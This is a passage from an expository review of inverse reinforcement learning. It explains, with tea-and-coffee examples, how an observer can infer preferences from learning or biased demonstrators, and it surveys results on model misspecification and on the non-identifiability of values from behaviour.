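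For the elimination rule, the observer's error is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of this limit. An observer who sees only the choices can therefore estimate the gaps nearly as well as one who has a complete record of how much the person enjoyed each cup.

With only two options, regret is the gap between them multiplied by the number of times the person tries the worse one. The observer's error is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the regret, so halving the error requires four times as much regret. For a given gap, someone who learns efficiently tries a worse option only about ln T times in T rounds. Going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million only doubles ln T, which reduces the observer's error by less than a third.

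Larger gaps are also harder to estimate, because the person abandons very bad options sooner. Guo and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with four options. Larger gaps are also harder to estimate when the person's errors are random.

### Why counting tries is not enough

Some sensible ways of learning don't reveal how much better one option is than another. Suppose the newcomer picks drinks at random for the first 464 of 10,000 mornings, then commits to the one with the highest average. Their average regret per morning approaches zero as the total number of mornings, T, grows, provided the random phase lengthens in proportion to T to the power 2/3. But how often they try each drink in that phase doesn't depend on how it tastes, so the observer learns which drink seemed best and nothing about how much worse the others were.

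This rules out any method that works for every demonstrator with vanishing regret. Even when the person does abandon worse options sooner, counting tries may not give accurate estimates of the gaps. Under many good learning rules, the number of tries is roughly proportional to ln T divided by the square of the gap, so the observer could estimate the gap as some constant times √(ln T / tries). But the right constant varies between rules and even between options. Guo and colleagues show that if the observer uses one constant for every option, the error doesn't shrink however long they watch.

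If the person follows the upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, their choices reveal the gap between the drinks' averages, which the count leaves out. Each morning they take the drink with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its average so far plus C(n), where n is now the number of times they have tried that drink. The last time they choose coffee before going back to tea, the two optimistic estimates must be almost equal, so tea's average minus coffee's is about C for coffee minus C for tea.

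Suppose this happens on the 200th coffee. If the person has had 9,000 cups of tea by then, the gap is about 0.303 − 0.045 = 0.26. In a kitchen with a dozen similar drinks, they might have had only 1,000 cups of tea, and the gap would be about 0.303 − 0.136 = 0.17. Under the elimination rule, 200 tries meant a gap of 0.61. So to estimate the gap, the observer needs to know both the person's rule and what else they had tried when they gave up.

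An observer that knows the form of the rule but not how cautious the person is can still recover every gap up to a common factor. It could conclude that water is twice as far behind tea as coffee is, but not how large either gap is. The same is true of inference from choice frequencies when β is unknown.

### Batteries and genes

Guo and colleagues tested the method on searches that scientists might run. One used data on battery-charging protocols, where the payoff is the number of charging cycles a battery lasts. A laboratory looking for the best protocol tries the poor ones less and less. The observer sees the order of the experiments but not their results, and must infer from that order how long a battery lasts under each protocol.

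With 20 protocols, the estimates improved as the search went on. The test also compared two temperature settings. Lifetimes ranged from 901 to 962 cycles at one setting and from 573 to 1,208 at the other. A protocol with a similar lifetime at both settings was easier to estimate at the one with the narrower range, because it was closer to the best there and so the search tried it more often.

The other test used a study of about 13,000 fruit-fly genes that might help the influenza virus replicate. The search looked for the most important genes in sets of 100, 200 or 400. One gene was in all three sets, and the error in estimating its effect hardly depended on the size of the set.

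The lifetimes and gene effects came from real data (with some physical simulation for the batteries), but a computer following the UCB rule made all the choices. These tests show that the estimates work when the observer knows the rule exactly. Such knowledge is plausible when a laboratory plans its experiments with standard software, but much less plausible when a person is choosing drinks.

*One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to large sets of options whose values depend on shared features. One of its tests used a sequence of choices built from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings.

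### If the observer knows only that the person improves

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what the observer can infer without knowing the person's rule. They consider two weaker assumptions, in a setting where each action always gives the same reward.

If we assume only that the person's regret vanishes, an observer can learn the best action by always guessing the person's last action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an assistant that acts on these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than the person does. But the observer can't learn the values of the other actions. Someone who happens to take tea on the first morning and never tries anything else has no regret if tea is worth 1 and every other drink is worth 0, or if all the drinks are equally good. Any estimate of the values must be badly wrong in at least one of these cases,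 however long the observer watches.

The second assumption is that the person's choices converge to Boltzmann-rational ones. At each step they choose according to their current estimates of the rewards, which approach the true values, with a fixed β that the observer knows. The observer can then recover the values, up to an added constant, from the overall frequency of each choice, just as it would for someone who had always known what they liked.

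| What the observer knows | Best action | Values of all actions | Final choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret vanishes | Learnable | Impossible | Impossible |
| Choices converge to Boltzmann | Conjectured | Learnable | Conjectured |

The table applies to both repeated choices and tasks with several states. The conjectures are about how fast the observer's total error would grow. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a guarantee for the choice probabilities would imply one for the best action, but they haven't proved either guarantee.

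Under Boltzmann choice, the observer can recover the person's values because the person never stops making random errors, and the learning period only distorts the estimate. The positive result for Boltzmann choice therefore gives less support than it might seem to the idea that early mistakes are informative. Suppose the person has values of (3, 2, 0) and β = 1 but chooses at random for the first 100 mornings, then follows Boltzmann choice. After 1,000 mornings, the overall frequencies imply that tea is worth 2.33 more than water instead of 3. After 10,000 mornings, they imply 2.91. This observer has to wait for later choices to outweigh the early mistakes, whereas Guo and colleagues' observer depends on those mistakes.

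### Recovering what the person believes

Guo and colleagues' two rules involve no deliberate randomness, but people often explore at random. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, study demonstrators who do so, including those who use Thompson sampling, which means choosing each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the payoffs so far. The observer doesn't need to know the exact rule, provided it is close to a family of rules in which

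probability of an option = v((believed value − κ) / uncertainty)

Here v is a fixed S-shaped curve, and κ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The person's uncertainty about an option depends on how often they have tried it, so the observer can calculate that uncertainty if it knows how uncertain the person was at the start and how much payoffs vary.

Suppose the uncertainty is 0.2 for tea and 0.33 for coffee, and the person currently chooses tea 80% of the time. Suppose also that v is the cumulative normal curve, which reaches 80% at 0.84 and 20% at −0.84. The person must therefore believe that tea is 0.84 × 0.2 = 0.17 above the threshold and coffee is 0.84 × 0.33 = 0.28 below it, a gap of 0.45.

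The calculation becomes unreliable once the person has settled. With the same uncertainties, taking tea 99.9% of the time would imply a gap of 1.64, and 99.99% a gap of 1.97. The observer would need thousands of choices to tell these apart. The probabilities are also hard to estimate earlier, because they change as the person learns. In one simulation, Petriconi and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the demonstrator update its beliefs only after every 500 to 2,000 choices, which few people would do.

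The gaps recovered here are the ones the person believes exist, and those beliefs may be wrong. If someone's first few coffees are burnt, they may stop drinking coffee and never discover that they would like it. An observer can infer from their choices how bad coffee seemed to them, but they would have to drink more of it to reveal how good it usually is. Guo and colleagues can estimate the true gaps because their demonstrators try each option often enough for bad luck to average out.

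### Learning demonstrators compared with settled ones

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) compares demonstrators who are still learning a task with noisily rational ones who already know it. The observer sees the outcome of each action but not how much the demonstrator likes that outcome.

In the simplest example, one button usually gives an apple and the other usually gives a banana. Suppose the machine is so faulty that each button gives either fruit half the time. A person who knows this has no reason to prefer one button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A person who is still learning doesn't know this, so after getting an apple from the left button, they become more likely to press it again if they prefer apples and less likely if they prefer bananas. With a reward of 1 for the fruit they like, −1 for the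 other, and β = 1, they would press it again 73% of the time if they prefer apples and 27% if they prefer bananas. Because they mistakenly believe the button matters, their choices are evidence of which fruit they want.

A second experiment used four reward functions that differed only by potential shaping, so a Boltzmann demonstrator that had finished learning behaved identically under all of them. With β = 5, the observer became certain of the correct reward function after watching up to 500 attempts by a demonstrator that was still learning. This result has limited practical value because potential shaping doesn't change which policies are better.

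The 5 × 5 gridworld is a fairer test. It had one hole and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4, giving 25 possible combinations. The learning demonstrator could reveal more about the rewards than the settled one at β = 2, but revealed less at β = 10. In small random decision problems, a learning demonstrator gave less information per attempt than a settled one but more in total over 200 attempts. Giles and Chan attribute this to the learning demonstrator reacting to each new experience, whereas the settled one keeps providing evidence about the same thing.

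The advantage can disappear over a short period. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how much an observer with the right model could infer from five choices among four options, on a scale where 0 means no better than the prior. A demonstrator who knew the best option but occasionally made a mistake scored 1.55, while the most revealing of five learning strategies scored 0.95.

In the "win-stay, lose-shift" strategy, payoffs are either 1 or 0, and the person repeats a choice after a 1 and switches at random after a 0. They never settle on one option, so they do badly on their own, but each choice shows whether the previous payoff was 1 or 0. When an assistant watched the person's choices and decided which option to take, the pair's regret over 50 rounds was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help.

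All of this depends on the observer realising that the person is still learning. In work by Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an observer that assumed the person was no longer learning ended up with a worse estimate than its prior for three of the five strategies. In Giles and Chan's gridworld, an observer that made the same mistake gave the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4% after 181 attempts. Assuming that a demonstrator was still learning when they were not was about as bad.

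Getting the details of the learning wrong usually did less harm than ignoring the learning altogether. Giles and Chan varied a setting from 0 to 1 that controlled how much demonstrators learned from the rewards that followed an action rather than from their own earlier estimates. When the true setting was 0.5, an observer that assumed any value between 0 and 0.8 gave the correct reward function a probability of at least 20%. Only the most extreme mismatches did as much harm as ignoring the learning.

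Methods for longer tasks need similar knowledge. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, look for the reward function that best explains each change in a demonstrator's policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) works from states and actions alone but assumes the observer knows how large a step the demonstrator takes with each update.

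In Giles and Chan's gridworld, an observer who wrongly assumed the demonstrator had finished learning did worst on the earliest attempts and improved as the demonstrator did. Giles and Chan think this justifies the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them. Rehearsal helps an observer who has no model of learning, but it also discards early mistakes that an observer with a good model could have used.

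## The objection that a wrong model of the bias does more harm than the bias does good

Suppose a person halves the value of anything a day away. They can have something worth 5 to them today or something worth 8 tomorrow, and they take the 5, because 8 tomorrow counts for only 4. An observer who assumes a daily discount factor of 0.99 wrongly concludes that tomorrow's option is worth at most 5 / 0.99, or about 5.05. An observer who knows that the factor is 0.5 concludes, correctly but less precisely, that it is worth at most 10.

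If today's amount varies, both observers will see the person switch at 4. The first will conclude that tomorrow's option is worth 4 / 0.99, or about 4.04, and the second that it is worth 4 / 0.5, or 8. Every later choice of this kind will fit the first observer's answer. If that observer then has to choose for the person between this option and one worth 6, with both available at once, it will pick the one worth 6.

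The biased demonstrators in Chan and colleagues' main experiments were informative because the observer had an exact model of each bias. Nobody has an exact model of a real person, so the practical case for learning from biased behaviour depends on how much harm an inexact model does.

### Mistaking a bias for noise

Chan and colleagues repeated their simulations with an observer that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice (β = 10), whatever the demonstrator's real bias was. In the random decision problems, this mistake mattered far more than which bias the demonstrator had. It could leave the observer with a worse estimate than it had before seeing any behaviour. The assumption also greatly harmed inference in the driving simulator.

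One of their gridworld examples shows how the error arises. The grid has one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A demonstrator who plans at most four steps ahead notices only the bottom reward and walks to it. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would take that route only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the two rewards are similar in size or that the bottom one is larger. But the short-sighted demonstrator would have ignored the top reward however large it was.

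The observer's model of the bias did not have to be exact to beat the Boltzmann assumption. When the observer knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong, it still did better in many cases. It also did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, mistaking someone who ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps for someone who discounts the future steeply, or the reverse.

The example of 5 today or 8 tomorrow shows both effects. Suppose the observer thinks tomorrow's option is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8. Its true value is 8, but the person discounts it and then chooses according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, so they take the 5 on 73.1% of days.

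| Discount rate the observer assumes | Predicted share taking the 5 if tomorrow's option is worth 4 | Predicted share if it is worth 8 | Value the observer settles on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 73.9% | 5.1% | 4 |
| 0.6 | 93.1% | 55.0% | 8 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 95.3% | 73.1% | 8 |

The observer that assumes 0.99 starts with a log loss of 0.69. After ten days its log loss will typically be about 16, so it gives the true value a probability of roughly one in nine million. The observer that assumes 0.6 is also wrong about the person, but it reaches the right answer because it has only two candidates and 8 fits better. If it considered every possible value, it would settle on 4 / 0.6, or about 6.7.

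An approximate model of the bias limits the damage, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that benefiting from the bias still requires a precise model. Each of their demonstrators had one bias, whereas real people have a mixture of biases, including some that nobody has described yet.

### When a slightly wrong model gives a very wrong answer

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which mistakes in a behavioural model are harmless. The observer assumes one model, but the person follows another. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward function that would produce the person's actual policy if the assumed model were correct. The mistake is harmless if that reward function is always equivalent to the true one, for instance because it ranks all policies in the same order. For models such as Boltzmann choice, this requires the person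 to behave exactly as the assumed model predicts for a reward function equivalent to the true one.

A wrong β passes this test because it only rescales the inferred values, so the ranking of all drinks and gambles over drinks stays the same.

The protection disappears if the observer knows some of the rewards from another source. Suppose it knows that the walk upstairs for tea reduces the tea's value by 0.5. If the person's β is really 0.4 and the observer assumes 1, it will infer that tea is worth only 0.4 more than coffee. It will then stay downstairs, although the real difference is 1 and the walk is worth making.

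Most other mistakes fail the test, so Skalse and Abate asked in their 2024 paper on sensitivity how large the errors can get. They therefore needed a way to measure the distance between two reward functions. Comparing the numbers directly works badly because (300, 200, 0) is far from (3, 2, 0) but leads to the same decisions, while (0.03, 0.02, 0) and (0, 0.01, 0.03) are very close but rank the drinks in opposite orders.

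Their measure, a STARC distance, first removes the differences that don't affect decisions. Among the versions of a reward function that differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, it takes the one whose values have the smallest sum of squares and rescales it so that this sum is 1. The distance between two reward functions is half the straight-line distance between their standardised versions. In the kitchen, which has only one state, standardising means subtracting the average value from each drink's value and then rescaling.

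| Inferred values (tea, coffee, water) | Distance from the true values (3, 2, 0) |
|---|---|
| (6, 4, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 2.9, 0) | 0.15 |
| (2, 3, 0) | 0.33 |
| (3, 0, 2) | 0.65 |
| (0, 1, 3) | 1 |

Two reward functions at distance 0 rank all policies in the same order, and two at distance 1 rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee that the error is below 0.5 is hardly better than a random guess. An observer who acts on the wrong reward function loses at most a constant times the distance, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

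The measure depends on the whole ranking, not just the top. In the table, (2, 3, 0) has the wrong favourite but is closer to the truth than (3, 0, 2), which has the right one. An assistant that only ever pours the favourite drink would do better with (3, 0, 2), even though its error in the table is larger.

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 3 shows that however small the difference between the person's real policy and the one the model predicts, the inferred reward function can rank policies in almost the opposite order to the true one. The theorem applies to every continuous behavioural model, meaning any model in which a slight change in rewards changes behaviour only slightly, such as Boltzmann choice.

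When the kitchen values are tiny, a discrepancy of about one percentage point in the choice shares is enough to reverse the ranking. With β = 1, a person with values of (0.03, 0.02, 0) for tea, coffee and water chooses them 33.8%, 33.4% and 32.8% of the time. With values of (0, 0.01, 0.03), the shares are 32.9%, 33.2% and 33.9%.

Skalse and Abate agree that this example isn't too worrying on its own, since few people are so close to indifferent. But excluding small values doesn't help, because large values can be just as close together. Values of (100.03, 100.02, 100) and (100, 100.01, 100.03) produce the same frequencies as before. The theorem holds whenever the observer considers every reward function of a given size, including ones like these. If the observer knew that the person's favourite drink was worth at least 1 more than their least favourite, an error of one percentage point could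 not reverse the ranking.

This standard is so strict that even an observer with exactly the right model can fail to meet it, because estimating a policy from a limited sample also introduces a small error.

### Hidden rewards that cancel out

By Theorem 4, any error in the discount rate, however small, can lead to a distance of 0.5 or more. The theorem applies to every behavioural model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational choice, and to any environment in which the person's actions affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate point out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal, so some error in the rate is almost certain.

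In the earlier example, a person with a discount rate of 0.9 chooses between coffee worth 2 now and tea worth 3 after a one-step wait. Waiting is worth 2.7 to them, which is 0.7 more than the coffee. An observer who assumes a rate of 0.91 can explain their behaviour with a wait worth 0 and tea worth 2.97, which is nearly right. But a wait worth −91 and tea worth 102.97 explain the same behaviour equally well, since −91 + 0.91 × 102.97 is also 2.7. At the person's real rate, waiting would be worth only −91 + 0.9 × 102.97 = 1.67 under the second explanation. That is less than the coffee's 2, so the observer would conclude that the person should take the coffee.

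The second explanation adds 100 to the tea and takes 91 off the wait. These changes cancel at a rate of 0.91, but at 0.9 they leave a difference of 100 × 0.01 = 1. If the error in the rate were ten times smaller, adding 1,000 to the tea would leave the same difference. Theorem 4 therefore holds for any error, however small, but only if the observer considers enormous hidden rewards plausible.

Theorem 5 is the equivalent result for the environment's dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes. Suppose a machine gives strong or weak tea with equal probability, but the observer believes that strong tea comes 51% of the time. From the person's choices, the observer infers that using the machine is worth 3 on average. Values of 3 for both kinds of tea would explain this, but so would 150 for strong tea and −150 for weak tea, because 0.51 × 150 − 0.49 × 150 = 3. With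 the real probabilities, the machine would be worth 0 on average under the second pair of values. The same thing happens if the observer knows the real probabilities but is wrong about what the person believes they are.

Skalse and Abate conclude that accurate inferences about real people may be too difficult to guarantee. They suggest that researchers examine learned reward functions carefully, design methods that tolerate wrong models, and combine behaviour with other information.

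### When the error stays in proportion

A slightly wrong model can also lead to only slightly wrong rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this under stronger assumptions. The observer knows the general form of the reward function and estimates one or more unknown numbers in it, such as how much a goal is worth, by finding the values that make the observed actions most likely. The paper measures the behavioural model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for a perfect model. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the real probability of the person's action to the probability the model gives it.

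They first give an example in which a wrong model of a person leads to a badly wrong inference. Suppose a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether they prefer low or high numbers. The observer assumes Boltzmann choice. The person does choose this way, except that when their θ is close to 0, they are a billion times more likely than the Boltzmann model predicts to choose a number in a tiny region next to 1. If the observer sees only one choice from a person whose θ is close to 0, and it falls in that region, the observer will conclude that θ is close to 1, which is as wrong as possible.

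The two policies are still close because the region is so small. If it is a trillionth wide, the person chooses from it less than once in a thousand tries. Hong and colleagues prove that one can construct such a counterexample for any dataset in any problem with continuous actions. But the person's bias has to be at exactly the actions that the observer happens to see, which they argue is unlikely in practice.

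Their positive result, Theorem 3, rules out such cases by assuming that policies are strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, if one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. It can then have only one peak, and θ cannot move far from the peak without making the action noticeably less likely. Under this assumption,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

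The average is over datasets, and the divergence is calculated with the person's true reward function, over only the states they visit. The upper limit on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the limit on the error requires reducing the divergence to a quarter. The theorem assumes that an observer with the correct model would recover θ exactly from the data, so it leaves out sampling error.

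In the kitchen, suppose tea is worth 1 more than coffee and β = 1, but out of habit the person takes coffee a little too often. The habit lowers the logarithm of the tea-to-coffee ratio by 0.3, so they choose tea 66.8% of the time instead of 73.1%. The divergence is about 0.0096. An observer who doesn't know about the habit infers a gap of 0.7, an error of 0.3. If the observer considers only gaps between −1 and 1, c is about 0.17 and the theorem limits the error to 0.34, close to the actual error. If it considers gaps between −3 and 3, c falls to 0.034 and the limit rises to 0.75. Allowing larger gaps weakens the guarantee because choice probabilities hardly change once one option is much better than the other.

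Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence that results from particular biases. For a wrong discount rate, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in the rate) / ((1 − assumed rate)(1 − true rate))

and there is a similar formula for wrong beliefs about the dynamics. This looks like the opposite of Skalse and Abate's Theorem 4, since a small error in the rate now has a limited effect. However, the limit is very loose. With two actions, rewards of up to 3, and rates of 0.90 and 0.91, it comes to 13.3, which would allow a model to underestimate the probability of the person's choices by a factor of about 600,000. The formulas show that the error must eventually vanish as the model improves. The evidence that it is tolerable for models of realistic quality comes from experiments.

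### Grids, a moon landing and ten people

The first experiments used three 8 × 4 grids with lava, a goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping point worth 1. On 30% of moves, the demonstrator slipped in an unintended direction. The observer assumed that the demonstrator was noisily rational and understood all this. It had to estimate the goal's value from 64 possibilities between 1 and 4.

Some demonstrators underestimated the risk of slipping, so they headed for the distant goal even when the stopping point was safer. Others were short-sighted and settled for the stopping point. In both cases, stronger biases led to larger errors in the estimated value of the goal, but small divergences led only to small errors. In one grid, a mistaken belief about slipping raised both the error and the divergence especially fast. The divergence was therefore a better guide to the error than the size of the mistaken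 belief.

The next experiments used *Lunar Lander*, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's location from the demonstrator's steering. Some simulated demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines would accelerate the craft, and others had not finished learning the game. Again, the observer's error rose gradually with the divergence.

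Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a simplified version. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was off-centre. The researchers trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and treated its policy as the real human one. They gave the observer a series of models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. As the share of human behaviour in the model grew, both the divergence and the error in the observer's estimate of the pad's position fell.

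One strength of this experiment is that the researchers had placed the pad themselves, so they knew the right answer, which is rarely possible with human preferences. But each improvement to the model added more of the policy that the observer was trying to explain. Researchers modeling real people have no such policy to add, and a new theory of a bias might fix one part of their model while making another worse. The experiment also had only one unknown number and combined ten people into a single imaginary player.

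### Why the theorems point in different directions

These results don't contradict each other, mainly because they allow different reward functions. Strong log-concavity rules out the hidden rewards behind Skalse and Abate's Theorems 4 and 5, because it does not allow two different values of the unknown numbers to explain the behaviour equally well. Under the observer's model, a wait worth 0 with tea worth 2.97 produces the same behaviour as a wait worth −91 with tea worth 102.97. Strong log-concavity can therefore hold only if the observer excludes such alternatives in advance, as Hong and colleagues do by assuming that the only unknown is the value of the goal or the position of the pad.

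Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases more than one reward function fits the data best. They also call Hong and colleagues' condition of strong log-concavity "rather opaque" because Hong and colleagues don't establish when to expect it. Hong and colleagues give a simple case where it fails. On a 3 × 3 grid, going up from the centre is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. A person with θ = 3 and a person with θ = 7 are equally likely to go up, so if the observer sees only that choice, a tiny error in the model could move the observer's estimate from one value to the other.

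The two groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues compare the inferred numbers directly with the true ones, which makes sense for the position of a landing pad but not for a full list of rewards, where doubling every number changes nothing important. They considered measuring how well the inferred reward function would work in a new environment, but note that some environments would magnify even a tiny error, so the error there has no general limit. This gap is serious because people often infer rewards in order to use them in a new environment.

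Another difference is between the worst case and the typical one. In Skalse and Abate's framework, a model fails if even one pair of reward functions leads to a large error. They acknowledge that most pairs might not lead to one, and they describe a way to relax the requirement. If the true reward function probably belongs to a smaller set, such as the set of simple ones, and the observer always chooses from that set when it can, the model only needs to be robust within the set. An observer that prefers simple reward functions would be unlikely to infer a penalty of 91 for waiting.

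The pessimistic theorems are therefore a good argument against an observer that treats every possible reward function as a candidate, but a weaker one against an observer that has a roughly correct model and only a few numbers to estimate. The observer in Chan and colleagues' random decision problems was closer to the second kind because it had only 64 candidates, which helps explain why it could cope with assuming the wrong strength of bias. However, Skalse and Abate warn that a restricted set of candidates must still include the true reward function.

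### A bias that more data cannot remove

A more recent result describes an intermediate case, in which a wrong model does limited but permanent damage. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that chooses the environments in which to watch a demonstrator. Its main theorems assume that the demonstrator behaves exactly as the observer expects. An appendix instead assumes that a slightly different reward function would explain the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment, as might be the case for someone slightly mistaken about the aim of the task.

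The observer's loss then has two parts, up to constant factors. One comes from limited data and shrinks as the observer watches more demonstrations. The other is proportional to the demonstrator's own suboptimality, meaning how much they lose by acting on the slightly different reward function, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. With enough demonstrations, an observer watching a nearly optimal demonstrator will therefore become nearly optimal too.

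The result also covers a demonstrator whose choices are more or less random than the observer assumes. The extra loss grows at most with the square of the relative error in β, so a 20% error allows four times as much loss as a 10% error. Skalse and Abate find that a wrong β is harmless. The results differ because Villin and colleagues assume that the demonstrator tries to maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping choices random. The overall scale of the rewards then matters, because it determines how much reward is worth giving up for the bonus.

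Short-sightedness doesn't generally fit this assumption. The person who halves the value of anything a day away treats an option worth 8 as worth 4 if it is one day away and 2 if it is two days away. An observer that assumes a rate of 0.99 would infer that the option is worth 4.04 in the first case and 2.04 in the second. No single value explains both choices under that model. The guarantee doesn't apply here, but an observer that varies the delay would at least have a chance to notice that its model was wrong.

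### Mistakes about options, information and plans

An observer can understand a person's biases perfectly and still misjudge their situation, for example by being wrong about which options they have. If the tea has run out and the assistant doesn't know, it will take a cup of coffee as evidence that the person prefers coffee to tea. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020) and, according to Skalse and Abate, found that it could be catastrophic in some cases. The harm depends on the option. If the person would never have chosen the missing drink, not knowing that it is missing makes little difference to what the assistant infers.

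In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans discuss this problem and two others: wrong assumptions about what people know and about what they are planning. Suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes they knew it was closed will wrongly conclude that they wanted a walk rather than a drink. Similarly, someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences.

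Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task. The work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings an unknown reward that is slightly smaller the later she finishes. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all. Alice waits until the last day, as people often do with tasks they care about.

One observer assumed that Alice was rational apart from an unknown amount of noise. After six days of watching her relax, it was very confident that she didn't care about the task, meaning that the reward was worth less to her than the work. When she finally did the task, the observer attributed the whole sequence to a lot of noise, so after nine days its estimate of what she wanted was roughly back where it had started. A second observer allowed for the possibility that Alice discounted the future hyperbolically,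 estimated how strongly from her choices, and never became confident that she didn't care.

Long-term plans create a different problem, because a wrong explanation can predict behaviour almost perfectly. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who believes the person enjoys boring work will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. An observer who understands the goal could be right every time, but a small error about how the person plans to reach it might bring that observer's accuracy below 99%. Anyone judging the two explanations by their predictions would then choose the wrong one. The mistake would become obvious only if a shortcut to the goal appeared, since the chosen model would predict that the person would keep doing the boring work.

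Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour has more detail, so understanding a person's goal should improve the predictions. Someone studying for an exam, for instance, reads different things from someone reading for pleasure. They think this is reasonable but reply that better theories don't always predict better in practice. Their example is that language models which treated text as a simple sequence of words had predicted the next word better than models built on grammatical structure. They suggest identifying the predictions most closely connected to what the person wants and concentrating on getting those right.

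A model that predicts someone's behaviour perfectly might still be wrong about their values. Steinhardt and Evans describe a long-term smoker, Bob, who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or expects to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations, including ones that have never happened. An assistant that accepted this theory might offer him cigarettes. Most people would say that Bob is addicted and doesn't value smoking, but they would be relying on knowledge of addiction that an observer who saw only his choices would lack.

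## The argument that biases and values cannot be separated from behaviour alone

Bob's smoking is explained equally well by his valuing it and by his being addicted without valuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove that everyone's behaviour is ambiguous in this way in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They write a person's policy as π = p(R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a "planner", the function that turns R into π. The planner contains everything about how the person chooses, including their biases, and an observer's behavioural model is a guess at it. The observer sees π and wants to know R, but doesn't know p either.

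Theorem 1 of "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the given policy. Behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

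### Three accounts of the tea drinker

Suppose a person takes tea whenever there is any, coffee when the tea has run out, and water only when there is nothing else. At least three explanations fit this behaviour.

| Account | Values of tea, coffee and water | How the person chooses | What an assistant should pour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect chooser | (3, 2, 0) | Takes the best drink | Tea |
| Perverse chooser | (−3, −2, 0) | Takes the worst drink | Water |
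| Creature of habit | (0, 0, 0) | Follows a routine, whatever the drinks are worth | Anything |

An observer that starts by giving each account a probability of one third will still do so after 500 mornings. Gambles don't help the observer. Offered coffee or the faulty machine, the perfect chooser uses the machine when p, its chance of giving tea, is above two-thirds. The perverse chooser expects −3p from the machine and −2 from coffee and aims for the lower number, so they also switch at two-thirds. Random errors don't help either, since β = −1 with values of (−3, −2, 0) gives the same choice frequencies as β = 1 with (3, 2, 0). Every earlier calculation from choice frequencies assumed that β was positive.

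Amin and Singh could resolve much of the ambiguity about perfect choosers by changing the environment. Changing it doesn't help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and the three accounts still predict the same behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, consider adding the assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This rules out planners that change arbitrarily from one task to the next, but it doesn't rule out someone who picks the worst option in every task.

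An assistant can do little to protect itself against this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which says that whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest loss possible. Suppose there are two drinks, each worth between −1 and 1, so the largest possible loss is 2 per cup. An assistant that always pours tea might lose the full 2, while one that chooses by tossing a coin loses at most 1 on average, and no other rule guarantees a smaller loss.

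### Why preferring the simplest account doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program, so an explanation 100 bits longer than its rival starts out about 10³⁰ times less probable.

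Their argument concerns extreme versions of the three accounts, which they call degenerate. The perfect chooser gets a reward of 1 for doing what the person actually does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The perverse chooser has the opposite rewards and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The creature of habit values nothing and follows the person's whole policy as a routine.

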